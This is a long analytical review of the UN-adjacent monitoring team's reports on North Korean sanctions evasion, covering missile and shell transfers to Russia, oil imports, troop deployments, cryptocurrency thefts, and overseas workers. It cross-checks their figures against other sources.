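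At a Council meeting in June 2024, the director of Conflict Armament Research said its findings "irrefutably establish" that the missile was North Korean, according to JURIST's *Weapons expert presents evidence to UN Security Council linking North Korea* (2024). Russia's ambassador objected at a meeting the same month that the three UN experts came from Britain, South Korea and Japan, and called their report "classic made-to-order material". The choice of experts was narrow, but anyone can check the physical evidence, such as the number of bolts. A sceptic would still have to take on trust that the debris came from the Kharkiv strike, since the Ukrainian authorities collected it and moved it to Kyiv. Reuters' *Thousands of troops, millions of shells* (2025) provides some independent support for that origin. It reports that one of the agency's journalists reached a crash site in Kharkiv soon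 after the impact and noticed that the debris was unlike any he had seen, with larger fragments of heavier, cruder metal.

The wreckage also shows how North Korea gets its parts. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) counts more than 290 foreign electronic components in the Kharkiv missile, many carrying American brands. A brand name doesn't prove who made a part, however. Sue and colleagues found capacitors labelled "Rnboycan", apparently an imitation of the Japanese maker Rubycon, and bearings marked with the name of a company that said it had not made them.

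This evidence proves what kind of missile Russia was using, but is little guide to how many it received. The team cites Conflict Armament Research's work on five missiles, while the figure of at least 100 comes from an unnamed participating state. Ukraine's military intelligence gave Reuters a figure of 148 by the start of 2025. That is consistent with "at least 100", but Ukraine is a party to the war and may well have been the participating state's source too.

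### How many shells?

The team gives two estimates of ammunition side by side and does not reconcile them. The unnamed state estimates up to 9 million rounds in less than a year, while the OSC estimates 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. Because the larger figure covers the shorter period, the estimated rates differ by more than the totals do.

The OSC's method is public. Its analysts found 64 voyages by the four named ships in satellite images. For 41 voyages, they had pictures of the ship unloading in Russia. For the other 23, they had only pictures from the North Korean port of Rajin, and they compared the containers on the ship with those left on the pier. This gave a total of about 15,800 containers. They then worked out how many crates would fit in a container and how many rounds would fit in a crate.

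These last steps involve guesswork, because nobody could see inside the containers. *Inside the Pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet IStories, reports that the OSC took the mix of ammunition from Ukrainian sources: 60 per cent of the crates held 122 mm shells, 25 per cent 152 mm shells and 15 per cent 122 mm rockets. The OSC also assumed that about half of the crates of 122 mm shells held one shell and half held two.

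South Korea's military intelligence uses a different rule. It counted about 28,000 containers by 2025 and said they would hold more than 12 million rounds "if calculated with 152mm single shells". Defence Blog's *North Korea sent Russia over 12 million artillery shells* turned that condition into a fact in its headline. By February 2026 the South Korean count had reached about 33,000 containers and up to 15 million rounds, according to PISM's *Strategic Opportunism*, from a Polish foreign policy institute. Dividing rounds by containers makes the estimates easier to compare:

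| Estimate | Period | Voyages | Containers | Rounds | Rounds per container |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | January to mid-December 2024 | 49 | not given | up to 9 million | unknown |
| OSC with Reuters | September 2023 to March 2025 | 64 | 15,800 | 4.2 to 5.8 million | 266 to 367 |
| OSC with IStories | September 2023 to January 2026 | 112 | 29,488 | 8 to 11 million | 271 to 373 |
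| South Korea, in Defence Blog | to 2025 | not given | 28,000 | over 12 million | about 430 |
| South Korea, in PISM | August 2023 to February 2026 | not given | 33,000 | up to 15 million | about 455 |

Reuters published the dates of the OSC's 64 voyages, and 35 of them fall within the period the team's report covers. If those ships carried average loads, the OSC's estimate for that period would be 2.3 to 3.2 million rounds, about a third of the team's figure. The OSC missed some voyages, since clouds often hide the ports, but even 49 voyages with average loads would have brought only 3.2 to 4.4 million rounds.

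The team's list includes 82 mm rounds, which are much smaller than howitzer shells and which the OSC left out. They could account for some of the remaining difference, but there would have to be a great many of them. In April 2025 the top American general in Europe told Congress that North Korea had sent more than 13,000 containers in the past year. Nine million rounds in 13,000 containers would average almost 700 each, nearly twice the OSC's highest figure and well above South Korea's.

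One possible explanation is that someone used the wrong container count. At 450 rounds each, close to the South Korean rule, 20,000 containers would hold exactly 9 million rounds. But the team counted 20,000 containers from September 2023 onward and says the 9 million rounds arrived in 2024 alone. The match may be a coincidence, and the team does not show its calculation.

The OSC's later estimate of 8 to 11 million rounds covers almost two and a half years, so it doesn't support the 9 million figure. The OSC and IStories used nearly the same number of rounds per container as before but counted more voyages. IStories had obtained movement records for the ships, which revealed 32 deliveries that the satellites had missed, and the OSC assumed an average load for each. IStories estimates that deliveries averaged about 350,000 rounds a month, or about 4 million over the team's period. The true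 figure for 2024 was probably somewhat higher, since Ukraine says that deliveries had fallen by more than half by November 2025.

The same records make the team's count of 49 shipments quite believable and strengthen its case against the ships. On paper, the four ships made more than 100 trips to Busan in South Korea, but South Korean port registers show no visit by any of them. In February 2024, a sailor on the Maia-1 posted a video tagged "Busan, South Korea" in which a navigation screen showed that the ship was near Rajin. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also found continuing transfers in its own study of hundreds of commercial satellite images.

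So the trade and the ships are well established, but 9 million is probably too high and is best read as an upper limit. Even a single container of shells would breach the sanctions. Even the lower estimates are large in military terms. RUSI's *Brothers in Arms*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, calculates that the OSC's original range equals 29 to 40 per cent of all the rounds Russia had fired since deliveries began.

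The team does not compare shipments before and after the panel's end, so its report does not support the common reading, found in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, that their volume and speed increased. For ammunition, the dated voyages suggest a decrease. The OSC saw 36 voyages in the eight months up to the panel's closure and 28 in the ten and a half months that followed. The deployment of troops, however, began after the panel closed.

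### Oil

The oil comparison is simpler and much more favourable to the team. For 2024, two UN members reported deliveries of roughly 300,000 barrels of refined petroleum, about 60 per cent of the 500,000-barrel limit. That was below the first warning level, so the official figures gave no reason for a warning.

The OSC and the BBC had found that more than a dozen North Korean tankers called at an oil terminal in Russia's Far East 43 times between March and early November 2024. From images of the ships at sea, the analysts judged how low the hulls sat in the water and concluded that the tankers arrived empty and left about 90 per cent full. Using each ship's known capacity, they calculated that the tankers had carried more than a million barrels in total, or about 23,000 per visit.

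At that rate, North Korea would have reached its yearly limit on the 22nd visit. All 43 visits would have stayed within the limit only if the tankers had left less than half full, which does not fit the images. The estimate is probably low, because clouds covered the port throughout August and the analysts could not document any visits that month. Some of the 300,000 reported barrels may be part of the same million, so adding the two figures could count some barrels twice, but North Korea exceeded the limit either way.

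The evidence is weakest on the type of oil. The depth of a hull shows how heavy the cargo is, but not whether it is diesel or crude, and crude has its own, much higher limit. The team could have avoided this problem by including another BBC finding, that ships the UN had individually sanctioned made more than half of the visits. Russia should have impounded those ships whatever they were carrying.

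### The troops

For months, Russia and North Korea did not admit that North Korean soldiers were fighting in the war. Both governments confirmed it in April 2025, a month before the report came out. No other finding in the report has this kind of support. North Korea said on 28 April that Kim Jong Un had himself decided to send them under the two countries' 2024 treaty. On 7 May, the Russian ambassador told the Council that North Korean units had played "an active part" in retaking Russian territory, and thanked "our Korean brothers".

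The two governments confirmed that the troops were there, which is only part of the team's case. They argued that the deployment was lawful under the treaty, which promises military help if either country is attacked. But Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Charter obligations above those in other treaties, so the treaty would not excuse training that the Council had banned. The evidence of training is reasonably good. The report includes satellite images from 16 October 2024 of two Russian military sites with about 640 suspected North Korean soldiers between them. Two North Koreans captured in January 2025 also told Ukrainian interrogators that they had taken part in exercises at Russian training grounds, according to an intelligence document that Reuters reviewed.

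Estimates of the number of troops agree more closely than those for shells. The team's figures add up to a little over 14,000 by March 2025. Ukrainian officials also said 14,000, and South Korea's ambassador told the Council 15,000 that May. Security Council Report notes that a research institute funded by the South Korean government later counted 21,000 in four deployments up to December 2025. That count is consistent with the earlier figures because it includes later arrivals. It covers everyone North Korea had sent, so it does not measure the size of the force at any one time. A South Korean security source said that about 4,000 had been killed or wounded by January 2025.

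### Without a Russian member

The team says in its introduction that Russia worked to close the panel "to prevent independent scrutiny of its actions". The panel's Russian expert would not have agreed to that sentence. The team also states that Russia is violating the embargo, whereas the panel's last report described the arms shipments as still under investigation.

The panel could sometimes publish facts that embarrassed Russia, but it faced consequences for doing so. In spring 2023 it included a short passage and a photograph of rail traffic between Russia and North Korea, which it linked to the Wagner group. USIP's *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?* reports that Moscow was angry and that China then insisted the panel replace its British coordinator. The panel had also begun to look at the oil deliveries. Ashley Hess, who worked there until the end,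 told the BBC that the experts were tracking some of the ships and companies when they had to stop. The new monitoring team could take up that subject without Russia's permission.

Penton-Voak had argued in 38 North in April 2024 that monitoring would work best outside the UN, away from its political deadlock and "bureaucratic timidity". But Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's former finance expert, told Wit that an outside body would lack the credibility and impartiality to investigate. On military cooperation, the report mostly supports Penton-Voak, because its central claims have held up well and a panel that needed Russian consent would probably have published a much less detailed version of them.

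Still, a hostile colleague would have improved the text. A Russian expert would surely have asked how four ships could carry 9 million rounds in 49 shipments, and which government said so. The text also contains smaller errors. It mentions Korean characters on the missile's "barometers", but Conflict Armament Research had reported one handwritten character on one barometer. A footnote cites the draft resolution that Russia vetoed, instead of the panel's report, for the panel's estimate of North Korean workers abroad. Neither error affects a finding, but someone who wants to discredit the document could easily catch both.

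The missile inspection would have faced the toughest review. Sue and colleagues write that, under normal circumstances, the whole panel would have agreed on a record of the inspection for publication in August or September 2024. The Russian and Chinese members might have blocked the record, but if they had let it through, Russia would have found it much harder to call the work made to order.

The report also contains no reply from Russia or North Korea to the specific allegations, and the team does not say whether it asked for one. The BBC and Reuters put their findings to the Russian authorities before publication and reported receiving no answer.

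## The second report, on cyber theft and IT workers (October 2025)

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published its second report, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions*, on 22 October 2025, five months after the first. It covers January 2024 to September 2025 and deals mainly with how North Korea earns money online, through hackers who steal cryptocurrency and programmers who take remote jobs under false names. The team estimates that the thefts alone were worth about a third of North Korea's foreign currency income in 2024, before any losses in laundering.

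### How the two schemes work

A cryptocurrency is a digital token. A public record called a blockchain lists every transfer between addresses without naming the owners. Whoever holds the secret key to an address can send its tokens elsewhere within minutes. Exchanges, where people buy and sell tokens, hold large sums for their customers, which makes them the obvious target for thieves.

The largest theft took place in February 2025 at Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Bybit kept the tokens in a "cold wallet", which stays offline except when funds move, and its authorised staff had to sign each transfer. The hackers targeted Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the signing software. Probably posing as recruiters, they sent one of its developers a job test containing malicious code. The code let them into Safe{Wallet}'s network and then its cloud account, where they altered the page that Bybit's staff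 used to approve transfers. On 21 February the staff signed over control of the wallet while approving what looked like a routine internal transfer, and Bybit lost $1.46 billion.

The IT workers' scheme is slower. A programmer builds a false identity from stolen or forged documents, often with a computer-generated face, and applies for remote work. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the country where the programmer claims to live. A paid helper there keeps it running in a "laptop farm" while the programmer controls it from China, Russia or Laos. Christina Chapman, who ran such a farm from her home in Arizona, pleaded guilty in 2025. According to American court documents that the team cites, her scheme placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. The workers may keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent of their pay.

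### What North Korea stole and earned

The team lists 31 thefts worth $1.19 billion in 2024, about 50 per cent more than the value stolen in 2023. It lists nine worth $1.65 billion from January to September 2025, and the Bybit theft accounts for 89 per cent of that amount. The lists give the date, victim and amount of each theft, and the amounts add up exactly to the totals. Readers can therefore check the totals against the individual thefts, which they could not do in the same way for the first report's figure of 9 million shells.

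The team also names the hacking group it considers responsible, where it can. Sorting the 40 thefts by group gives this picture:

| Attributed to | Thefts | Amount in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor | 14 | 2,582 |
| CryptoCore | 7 | 82 |
| Citrine Sleet | 1 | 50 |
| IT workers | 10 | 23 |
| North Korea, no group identified | 8 | 100 |

The team counted only thefts it could attribute to North Korea "with a high degree of certainty", so it treats the totals as minimums.

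Its figures for the IT workers are much looser. It puts their 2024 earnings at $350 million to $800 million. It estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of them were working abroad in early 2025, mostly in China, with 150 to 300 in Russia and small groups in Laos, Cambodia and four African countries. Another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea. The team gives $10,000 a month as the average wage abroad and thinks those at home may earn about the same. At that rate, these workers together would earn between $174 million and $384 million a year, so most of the team's range is higher than its own numbers support. The headcount is conservative and dates from a few months later, which may explain part of the gap, but the lower end of the range looks safer.

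### From stolen tokens to cash

The team describes a nine-step routine for turning stolen tokens into ordinary money. The hackers first swap the tokens for widely traded ones such as Bitcoin. They run these through "mixers", which pool many users' tokens to hide where each came from, and through "bridges", which move value from one blockchain to another. They then hold the proceeds in wallets that no company controls. When they want cash, they convert the tokens into Tether, a token pegged to the dollar, and send it to private brokers. The brokers keep a share and pay ordinary money into bank accounts that North Koreans control, often under Chinese names.

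Most of these brokers are in China. The team names six traders, including Wu Huihui and Cheng Hung Man, and cites a US Treasury announcement of April 2023 for those two. It lists eighteen Chinese banks that North Koreans and their proxies have used, including the country's largest. Two of the bankers it names are North Korean. The team says one of them, Sim Hyon Sop, has moved IT workers' earnings through associates in the United Arab Emirates. The other, Yu Pu Ung, handled nearly $4 million in card payments from Shenyang in late 2023. Other helpers worked from Argentina, Cambodia, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine and Vietnam.

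The Bybit money is harder to trace through to cash. The team attributes at least $60 million in cash-outs, including some of the Bybit funds, to a broker in Russia, and more than $100 million to one in Hong Kong. Together, these amounts equal only about a tenth of what Bybit lost. The team states in one passage that North Korea had turned all the stolen Bybit funds into cash by September 2025, and in another that it had "likely" done so.

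Participating states had been giving China names, photographs and bank details since 2023. The team writes that China never indicated that it had acted on them, although it also reports that China sent home groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers, including IT workers, throughout 2024. Cambodia's central bank declined to renew the licence of the payments firm Huione Pay after three participating states complained about it, but the firm kept operating.

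### Which UN rules apply

The rules on North Korean labour apply directly to IT workers abroad. The ban on work permits in resolution 2375 and the duty to send workers home in resolution 2397 cover all types of job. The team only has to show that a programmer is North Korean and is earning money abroad, for example in Shenyang.

It is harder to show that programmers working from Pyongyang violate sanctions, because the duty to send workers home can't apply to people who are already there. The team still describes their work as a violation, arguing that it pays for weapons. That argument depends on the financial sanctions.

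Treating the thefts as sanctions violations depends on the same step. No provision in the team's annex of relevant resolutions forbids hacking an exchange, but paragraph 8(d) of resolution 1718 obliges states to freeze the assets of anyone on the UN sanctions list and of anyone acting for them. The Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, has been on that list since March 2016. By the team's account, TraderTraitor, CryptoCore and Citrine Sleet are all part of the bureau, so the tokens they steal become its assets, and states must freeze them when they can. Paragraph 11 of resolution 2094 also requires states to block financial services that could contribute to the weapons programmes.

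This is a reasonable reading, but it needs two inferences, from the theft to the group and from the group to the bureau. For the eight thefts with no identified group, the team cannot name a listed body and would have to rely on resolution 2270, which extends the freeze to other parts of the North Korean government that a state links to prohibited activities. The countries through which the money passes also have duties. An exchange that handles stolen tokens may put its home government in breach, even if neither knew where the tokens came from.

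The team does not trace particular stolen funds to a particular missile, and under the "could contribute" wording of resolution 2094 it doesn't have to. The arms deals in the report don't depend on that wording, because the embargo forbids the sales themselves, whatever the currency. According to the team, officials of North Korea's main arms dealer had a contract in late 2024 to sell portable air-defence missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in Tether.

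### Tracing a theft to North Korea

The second report relies on blockchain records, malicious code, court files and companies' own data about their users, rather than the satellite images and missile debris used in the first. The team thanks six companies for contributing directly. Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency, and Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, investigates computer break-ins. Palo Alto Networks and Sekoia.io study hacking campaigns, DTEX specialises in threats from a company's own staff, and Upwork runs a marketplace for freelance work.

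To attribute an attack, investigators group break-ins that share code, internet addresses, methods and types of victim, and then look for evidence of who carried them out. In one case, someone posing as a former contractor sent a developer at the finance platform Radiant Capital a file that installed hidden software and opened a harmless document as cover. The thieves took $50 million in October 2024. A participating state found a script that worked the same way, and the team printed its commands and the web address it contacted so that other companies can search their systems for it.

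The movement of the money is a second line of evidence. Anyone can follow the tokens on the blockchain, and the team lists 104 Bitcoin addresses that it attributes to the Hong Kong broker. If money from two thefts ends up at the same address, the same people may have carried out both, or the thieves may only share a broker. Evidence from the code and the break-in therefore matters too.

The team credits its theft totals jointly to a participating state, Chainalysis and Mandiant. It does not say what each contributed or give the evidence for each theft. Readers have to take less on trust for three of the four largest thefts, those from Bybit, the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin and the Indian exchange WazirX, because member governments had already publicly attributed them to North Korea.

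Elsewhere it is clearer who supplied which information. Chainalysis was the only source for the account of how a North Korean developer took $62.5 million from the online game Munchables in March 2024 and returned it the next day, apparently because he could not move it. An unnamed company supplied most of the detail on how workers build false identities and find jobs. Governments supplied much of the information on what happens inside North Korea and China, such as which ministry runs which front company, how many workers live where, and whose cards are used to pay whom.

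For many of those claims, the only footnote cites "MSMT Participating State information", which is as vague as anything in the first report. The team says it checked the content against multiple sources, but readers can't see a second source for the missile sale to Sudan.

The text contains some slips that an outside reviewer could have caught, though none changes the totals. It attributes at least $33.5 million in thefts up to May 2025 to CryptoCore, but the group's seven entries in the team's own lists add up to $82 million. The list names the Turkish exchange BTCTurk as a victim of TraderTraitor, while the text, relying on one company, describes it as a victim of IT workers. The team also writes that Bybit's customers withdrew $4 million after the theft, but the headline of the article it cites puts the figure at over $4 billion.

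### 38 North's assessment

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, published in December 2025, calls the report "one of the most comprehensive overviews" of North Korea's cyber activity. It praises the chart connecting hacking units and IT teams to bodies on the UN list, and the case studies of front companies. It also praises the description of the workers' methods in three phases: building an identity, finding work and collecting the pay. Banks and platforms can use this description to spot the workers.

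Its main criticism is that the team treats IT workers as an extension of the hackers, when many of them may only be earning wages for the state. Its example is Munchables, where the developer could write the code for a theft but had little idea how to launder the proceeds. The team's own figures are stronger evidence for this than that one case. IT workers account for $23 million of the listed thefts, less than 1 per cent, while they earn hundreds of millions in wages. A government should therefore concentrate on TraderTraitor if it is worried about theft, or on the payment accounts if it is worried about wages.

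38 North also found that the team describes many laundering techniques without showing how they fit together. Policymakers get "snapshots of illicit transactions" and can't tell which brokers North Korea could easily replace and which it depends on. Countries with few investigators would have to work that out for themselves. This criticism seems fair, because the team names more than thirty mixers, bridges, exchanges and similar services that North Koreans have used, including some of the world's biggest exchanges, but does not estimate how much went through each.

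### The briefing at UN headquarters

The participating states presented the report in New York on 12 January 2026. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the event as an open briefing, and UN Web TV's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) 2nd Report Rollout Event* lists it as a 75-minute side event. It was held in the UN's building but was not a meeting of the Security Council or the 1718 Committee.

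Jonathan Fritz, a senior US State Department official, based the legal case on resolution 2094, according to VOA's *Protecting the US from DPRK Cyber Crimes*. VOA's account of the briefing describes IT workers as "distinct from cyber actors", which is close to what 38 North had asked for. It also states that North Korea had converted all the Bybit money, omitting the team's qualifier "likely".

Japan's ambassador, Yamazaki (2026), said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki* that the report "does not intend to name and shame", although it prints people's photographs, passport numbers and bank accounts. He also offered help to any UN member that needed it and said that private-sector speakers would follow.

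*US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (O'Kane, 2026) quotes the department as saying that North Korea had stolen another $400 million in the three months since the report, bringing the total for 2025 above $2 billion. At a press briefing the same day, Fritz said only that he believed the year's total had passed $2 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Official*. The new total came from the United States, not from the team as a whole. Australia's ambassador put the thefts of 2024 at "at least 1.9 billion dollars" in the published text of his speech, *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) Second Report Launch Event* (Larsen, 2026), apparently a slip for the team's $1.19 billion.

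North Korea's UN mission called the team illegal that day but, as Fritz pointed out, did not call the findings inaccurate.

### Why companies helped

Christopher Watterson had predicted in 38 North that companies would be more willing than governments to help the team, and on this subject he was right. No company had a duty to answer a body without a UN mandate, but several had good reasons to. Upwork loses clients' trust if its freelancers turn out to be North Korean agents. Chainalysis and Mandiant sell protection against the hackers they describe, so an official report that relies on their work is good publicity. Selling protection also gives them an interest in making the threat look large, which is one reason the itemised list of thefts is so useful.

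Payment firms face more legal risk, since they can be penalized under American law for handling North Korean money. Payoneer told participating states that it had closed the accounts listed in one of the annexes, and PayPal sent a comment on how it monitors its dollar token. The first report contains nothing comparable from Russia. Amazon also responded after the report was published, because the team had repeated a 38 North finding that North Korean animators had worked on its productions. Amazon said that it had never hired the animators directly and that they were allegedly subcontractors of a studio it had used, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025).

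The team made it easy for companies to cooperate by stating that it does not assess any company's compliance programme or "assign culpability to particular services or companies". An exchange could therefore help without supplying evidence against itself. This policy may also explain why the report lacks figures on how much stolen money each service had handled, a gap that 38 North noticed, since publishing them would have come close to assigning blame.

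All six named contributors are based in participating states, five in the United States and one in France. The team credits no information to the Chinese banks on its list, or to the Russian companies that it says planned to hire North Korean programmers. Its short passage on artificial intelligence shows the same divide. OpenAI had itself reported in February 2025 that North Korean hackers were using its tools to debug code and research cryptocurrency. The team also writes that TraderTraitor obtained accounts with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, but its only source for that claim is a participating state.

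## The third report, on workers abroad, and advance notice to the countries named (September 2026)

The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out on 16 September 2026, almost eleven months after the second. It covers North Koreans whom their government sends abroad to earn money, including factory, construction, farm and medical workers as well as the programmers covered in the second report. The team also explains how it warned governments before publication that it would name their countries.

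### Where they work and what they keep

The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries, and that they earned $450 million to $800 million for their government in 2025. It puts 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia.

Between 2023 and 2025, 10,000 to 20,000 workers went home from China. But about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, and the team expects the number in China to grow. They work mostly in manufacturing, construction and restaurants, according to *North Korea's overseas workers fund the regime*, an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Some companies now spread small groups over dozens of sites, whereas before the pandemic they more often put hundreds of people in one factory.

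IT workers have had a harder time in China. Greig (2026), in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*, relates the team's account that Chinese authorities arrested a North Korean programmer in April 2025 for allegedly stealing military secrets. China then increased surveillance, and by July 2025 new IT workers were struggling to get in. One North Korean company leased a building in Sinuiju, on the North Korean side of the border, so its programmers could use the Chinese internet without entering China.

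Besides China and Russia, Greig lists Cambodia, Mongolia, Kyrgyzstan and ten African countries, including Senegal and Mozambique. Laos and Vietnam, where the Lowy Institute mentions North Korean IT personnel, would bring the total to 17. The team counts a country as "currently" hosting workers if it has hosted any since 2024, so some of the 17 may have none left. In their own announcement, reposted in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), the eleven governments describe the 17 countries only as "suspected" of still hosting workers.

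The team says the North Korean state confiscates 80 to 90 per cent of the workers' wages, and that some workers end up owing it money. *New Report Reveals Testimonies of North Koreans Exploited Across Russia* (2026), from Global Rights Compliance, a human rights foundation in The Hague, shows how this happens. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, the foundation interviewed 21 workers on building sites in three Russian cities, who earned about $800 a month and had to hand over a fixed quota of about $600. After further deductions for travel debts and living costs, some kept as little as $10. The quota alone is 75 per cent of the wage, so the team's figure seems about right if it includes some of the other deductions. Workers also told the UN's human rights office that they lost up to 90 per cent of their pay, according to a summary on ReliefWeb.

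These accounts overlap because Global Rights Compliance gave the team its testimonies from workers. New evidence on China appeared two months after the report. Radio Free Asia's *Internal ledgers show how Pyongyang steals wages from its workers in China* (2026) describes documents that the broadcaster calls the first to confirm to outsiders how North Korea classifies wage deductions.

### Student visas and drone factories

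The team writes that the Russian government has created a student visa scheme "to camouflage" North Korean workers as students. Its case studies include an arts and humanities college, a migration centre and Russia Post, the national postal service. It says Russia Post worked with a North Korean intelligence agency to bring in labourers. The Lowy Institute cites a Russian agricultural complex that contracted for fifty men and women as "student trainees".

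A later investigation by the foundation Global Rights Compliance supports this part of the report. It found that a network of Russian firms and individuals disguises employment as education, according to Reddy's *Overseas North Korean workers linked to Russia’s military supply chain* (2026). It also found North Koreans working for two companies that support Russia's military industry. One of the workplaces was a factory making military rations, according to The Straits Times' *Moscow, Pyongyang back network sending workers to Russian factories, report says* (2026).

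The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) is too generous to Russia in saying that the visas let it get round the sanctions without a formal breach. Resolution 2375 forbids work permits, and a student visa may allow Russia to say that it has issued none. But resolution 2397 is about North Koreans who earn income, which a "student" on a factory payroll does on any visa.

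The team also reports that North Koreans are building military drones in Russia, for instance at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. According to The Insider, the report puts as many as 25,000 of them in the drone industry. That is hard to reconcile with the team's own headcount, because it exceeds the low estimate for all North Korean workers in Russia and is five sixths of the high one. It would leave few people for the building sites, farms, logging camps and shipyards where North Koreans also work. The Lowy Institute links to a Euronews article about Russia "recruiting" up to 25,000 North Koreans for drone assembly, so the number may be a target. The claim that North Koreans work in the drone factories doesn't depend on this number.

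### Why the range is so wide

The maximum of 101,280 workers looks oddly exact for an estimate whose minimum is only about a third as large. The team appears to have added fairly exact counts for the small hosts to very rough ones for the two large hosts, China and Russia. Those two account for 35,000 to 100,000 workers, and all the other countries together have only 600 to 1,280.

China accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the minimum and the maximum. Even the team's figure for workers who left China has a margin of 10,000 people, which is as many as it thinks arrived the following year. Small groups in dozens of workplaces are also harder to count than hundreds of workers in one factory.

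Outsiders have a better check on the Russian number. The Lowy Institute links to an NK News report that Russia issued more than 36,000 visas to North Koreans in 2025, almost all for education. There may be fewer workers than visas, since some holders may have gone home before the end of the year and some may really be studying. But the visa count makes the upper part of the team's range for Russia, 15,000 to 30,000, more believable than the lower part. It also suggests fast growth, because North Korea sought Russian visas for 8,000 workers in 2024, according to the team's first report.

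The team says it has "high confidence" in its assertions, but does not attach the phrase to any number. It says it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites, but is confident because it evaluated the material and found that it "corroborates the MSMT's understanding" of the labour programme. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the team would presumably have been less likely to include an article that contradicted its understanding. High confidence is reasonable for the claim that North Korea still sends tens of thousands of people abroad to work. The team can be confident in the headcount mainly because the range is so wide.

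### Do the headcount and the income fit together?

The team says each worker in Russia generates an average of $7,500 a year in wages. Multiplying this by the Russian headcount gives $112.5 million to $225 million. The rest of the $450 million to $800 million would have to come from China and the smaller hosts.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total income in 2025 | $450 million | $800 million |
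| Workers in Russia, at $7,500 each | $112.5 million | $225 million |
| Left for all other countries | $337.5 million | $575 million |
| Workers in those countries | 20,600 | 71,280 |
| Income needed per worker | about $16,400 | about $8,100 |
| Income needed per worker, without IT workers | about $11,000 | about $4,800 |

On either estimate, the average worker outside Russia would have to bring in more than the average worker inside it. But the team also says monthly wages in Russia may be up to five times as high as in China, depending on the industry. At a fifth of the Russian wage, a worker in China would earn $1,500 a year. Even if all 101,280 workers earned the Russian average, the total would be $760 million, less than the team's upper figure. For 35,600 workers, it would be $267 million.

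IT workers are the obvious candidates to fill the gap, and they may earn up to $10,000 a month, according to a footnote in the report. In its second report, the team estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 of them worked abroad, mostly in China. At $10,000 a month, they would bring in $120 million to $240 million a year. The last row of the table subtracts this money and shows what the other workers would have to earn.

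The numbers now fit at the high end, where ordinary workers in China would need to bring in about $4,800 a year. That is roughly two thirds of the Russian average, which is possible if the fivefold difference applies only to some industries. At the low end the numbers still don't fit, because the workers would need to bring in about $11,000, almost 50% more than workers in Russia.

That calculation also assumes very high pay for the programmers. The second report gave $10,000 a month as the average wage abroad, but the third gives it as the most they "may" earn. 38 North summarises the second report's estimate of typical pay as $3,500 to $10,000. At $3,500, all the IT workers abroad would earn only $42 million to $84 million in total, and the Chinese restrictions of 2025 may have reduced their number.

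The low estimates of headcount and income need not both be right. Suppose there were 22,500 workers in Russia, 45,000 in China and 1,500 IT workers abroad, the middle of each range, and that ordinary workers in China earned between $1,500 and $4,800 a year. If IT workers earned $10,000 a month, the total would be about $415 million to $565 million. If they earned $3,500 a month, it would be about $300 million to $450 million. So IT workers could account for much of the difference, but the true total is probably nearer the bottom of the team's range than the top, and could be below it.

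The size of the gap also depends on what the team counts as income. The team says that the workers earned the money "for the DPRK government". The gap is larger than the table suggests if this excludes the 10 to 20 per cent that the workers kept, and smaller if it includes fees that employers pay to North Korean companies on top of wages.

The third report's total also casts doubt on the second report's estimate that IT workers alone earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. The upper figure equals the new maximum for all workers abroad. Subtracting the lower figure from the new minimum leaves $100 million for everyone else, less than the workers in Russia alone would earn. The two reports cover different years, and part of the IT income came from programmers living in North Korea, who may not count as overseas labour. Still, the new total fits much better with the $174 million to $384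 million implied by the second report's own headcount and wages.

### Comparison with the panel and independent research

In March 2024 the panel put the number of workers at more than 100,000, in about forty countries, a figure that the top of the team's range only just reaches. If both are right, either the workforce is now close to the top of the team's range or it has shrunk, perhaps by as much as two thirds. The Lowy Institute concludes from the report that the workforce may be "considerably larger" than previously thought. That seems wrong for the total, although the number in Russia has clearly grown.

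The count may have fallen from the panel's 40 countries to 17 partly because the team lists countries that hosted workers in the past in a separate annex. The team contacted 35 governments before publication, which is much closer to the panel's count.

In March 2026, Global Rights Compliance also gave a figure of 100,000 workers in forty countries, which Human Rights Watch repeats. Both numbers match the panel's so closely that they probably come from the panel, and if so, they don't independently support its estimate. The interviews are new evidence, but they covered 21 people on Russian building sites, so they can't show how many North Koreans work in China.

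Human Rights Watch also cites a 2024 estimate that workers outside IT earned North Korea about $500 million a year. That is $5,000 each for 100,000 people, a plausible average if pay in Russia is $7,500 and pay in China is lower. Adding the IT workers abroad would bring the total to about $540 million to $740 million, within the team's range. The team's income estimate is therefore reasonable for about 100,000 workers but difficult to reach with 35,600. If the team trusts its income figure, it probably could have raised the low end of its headcount estimate.

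News coverage has tended to simplify the range. Greig gives only the upper estimate, writing that the 17 countries host "about 100,000" North Koreans. Jung (2026), in *N. Korea’s overseas workers generate up to $800m a year*, gives the full ranges for headcount and income in the article but only the higher income figure in the headline.

### How the team warned 35 governments

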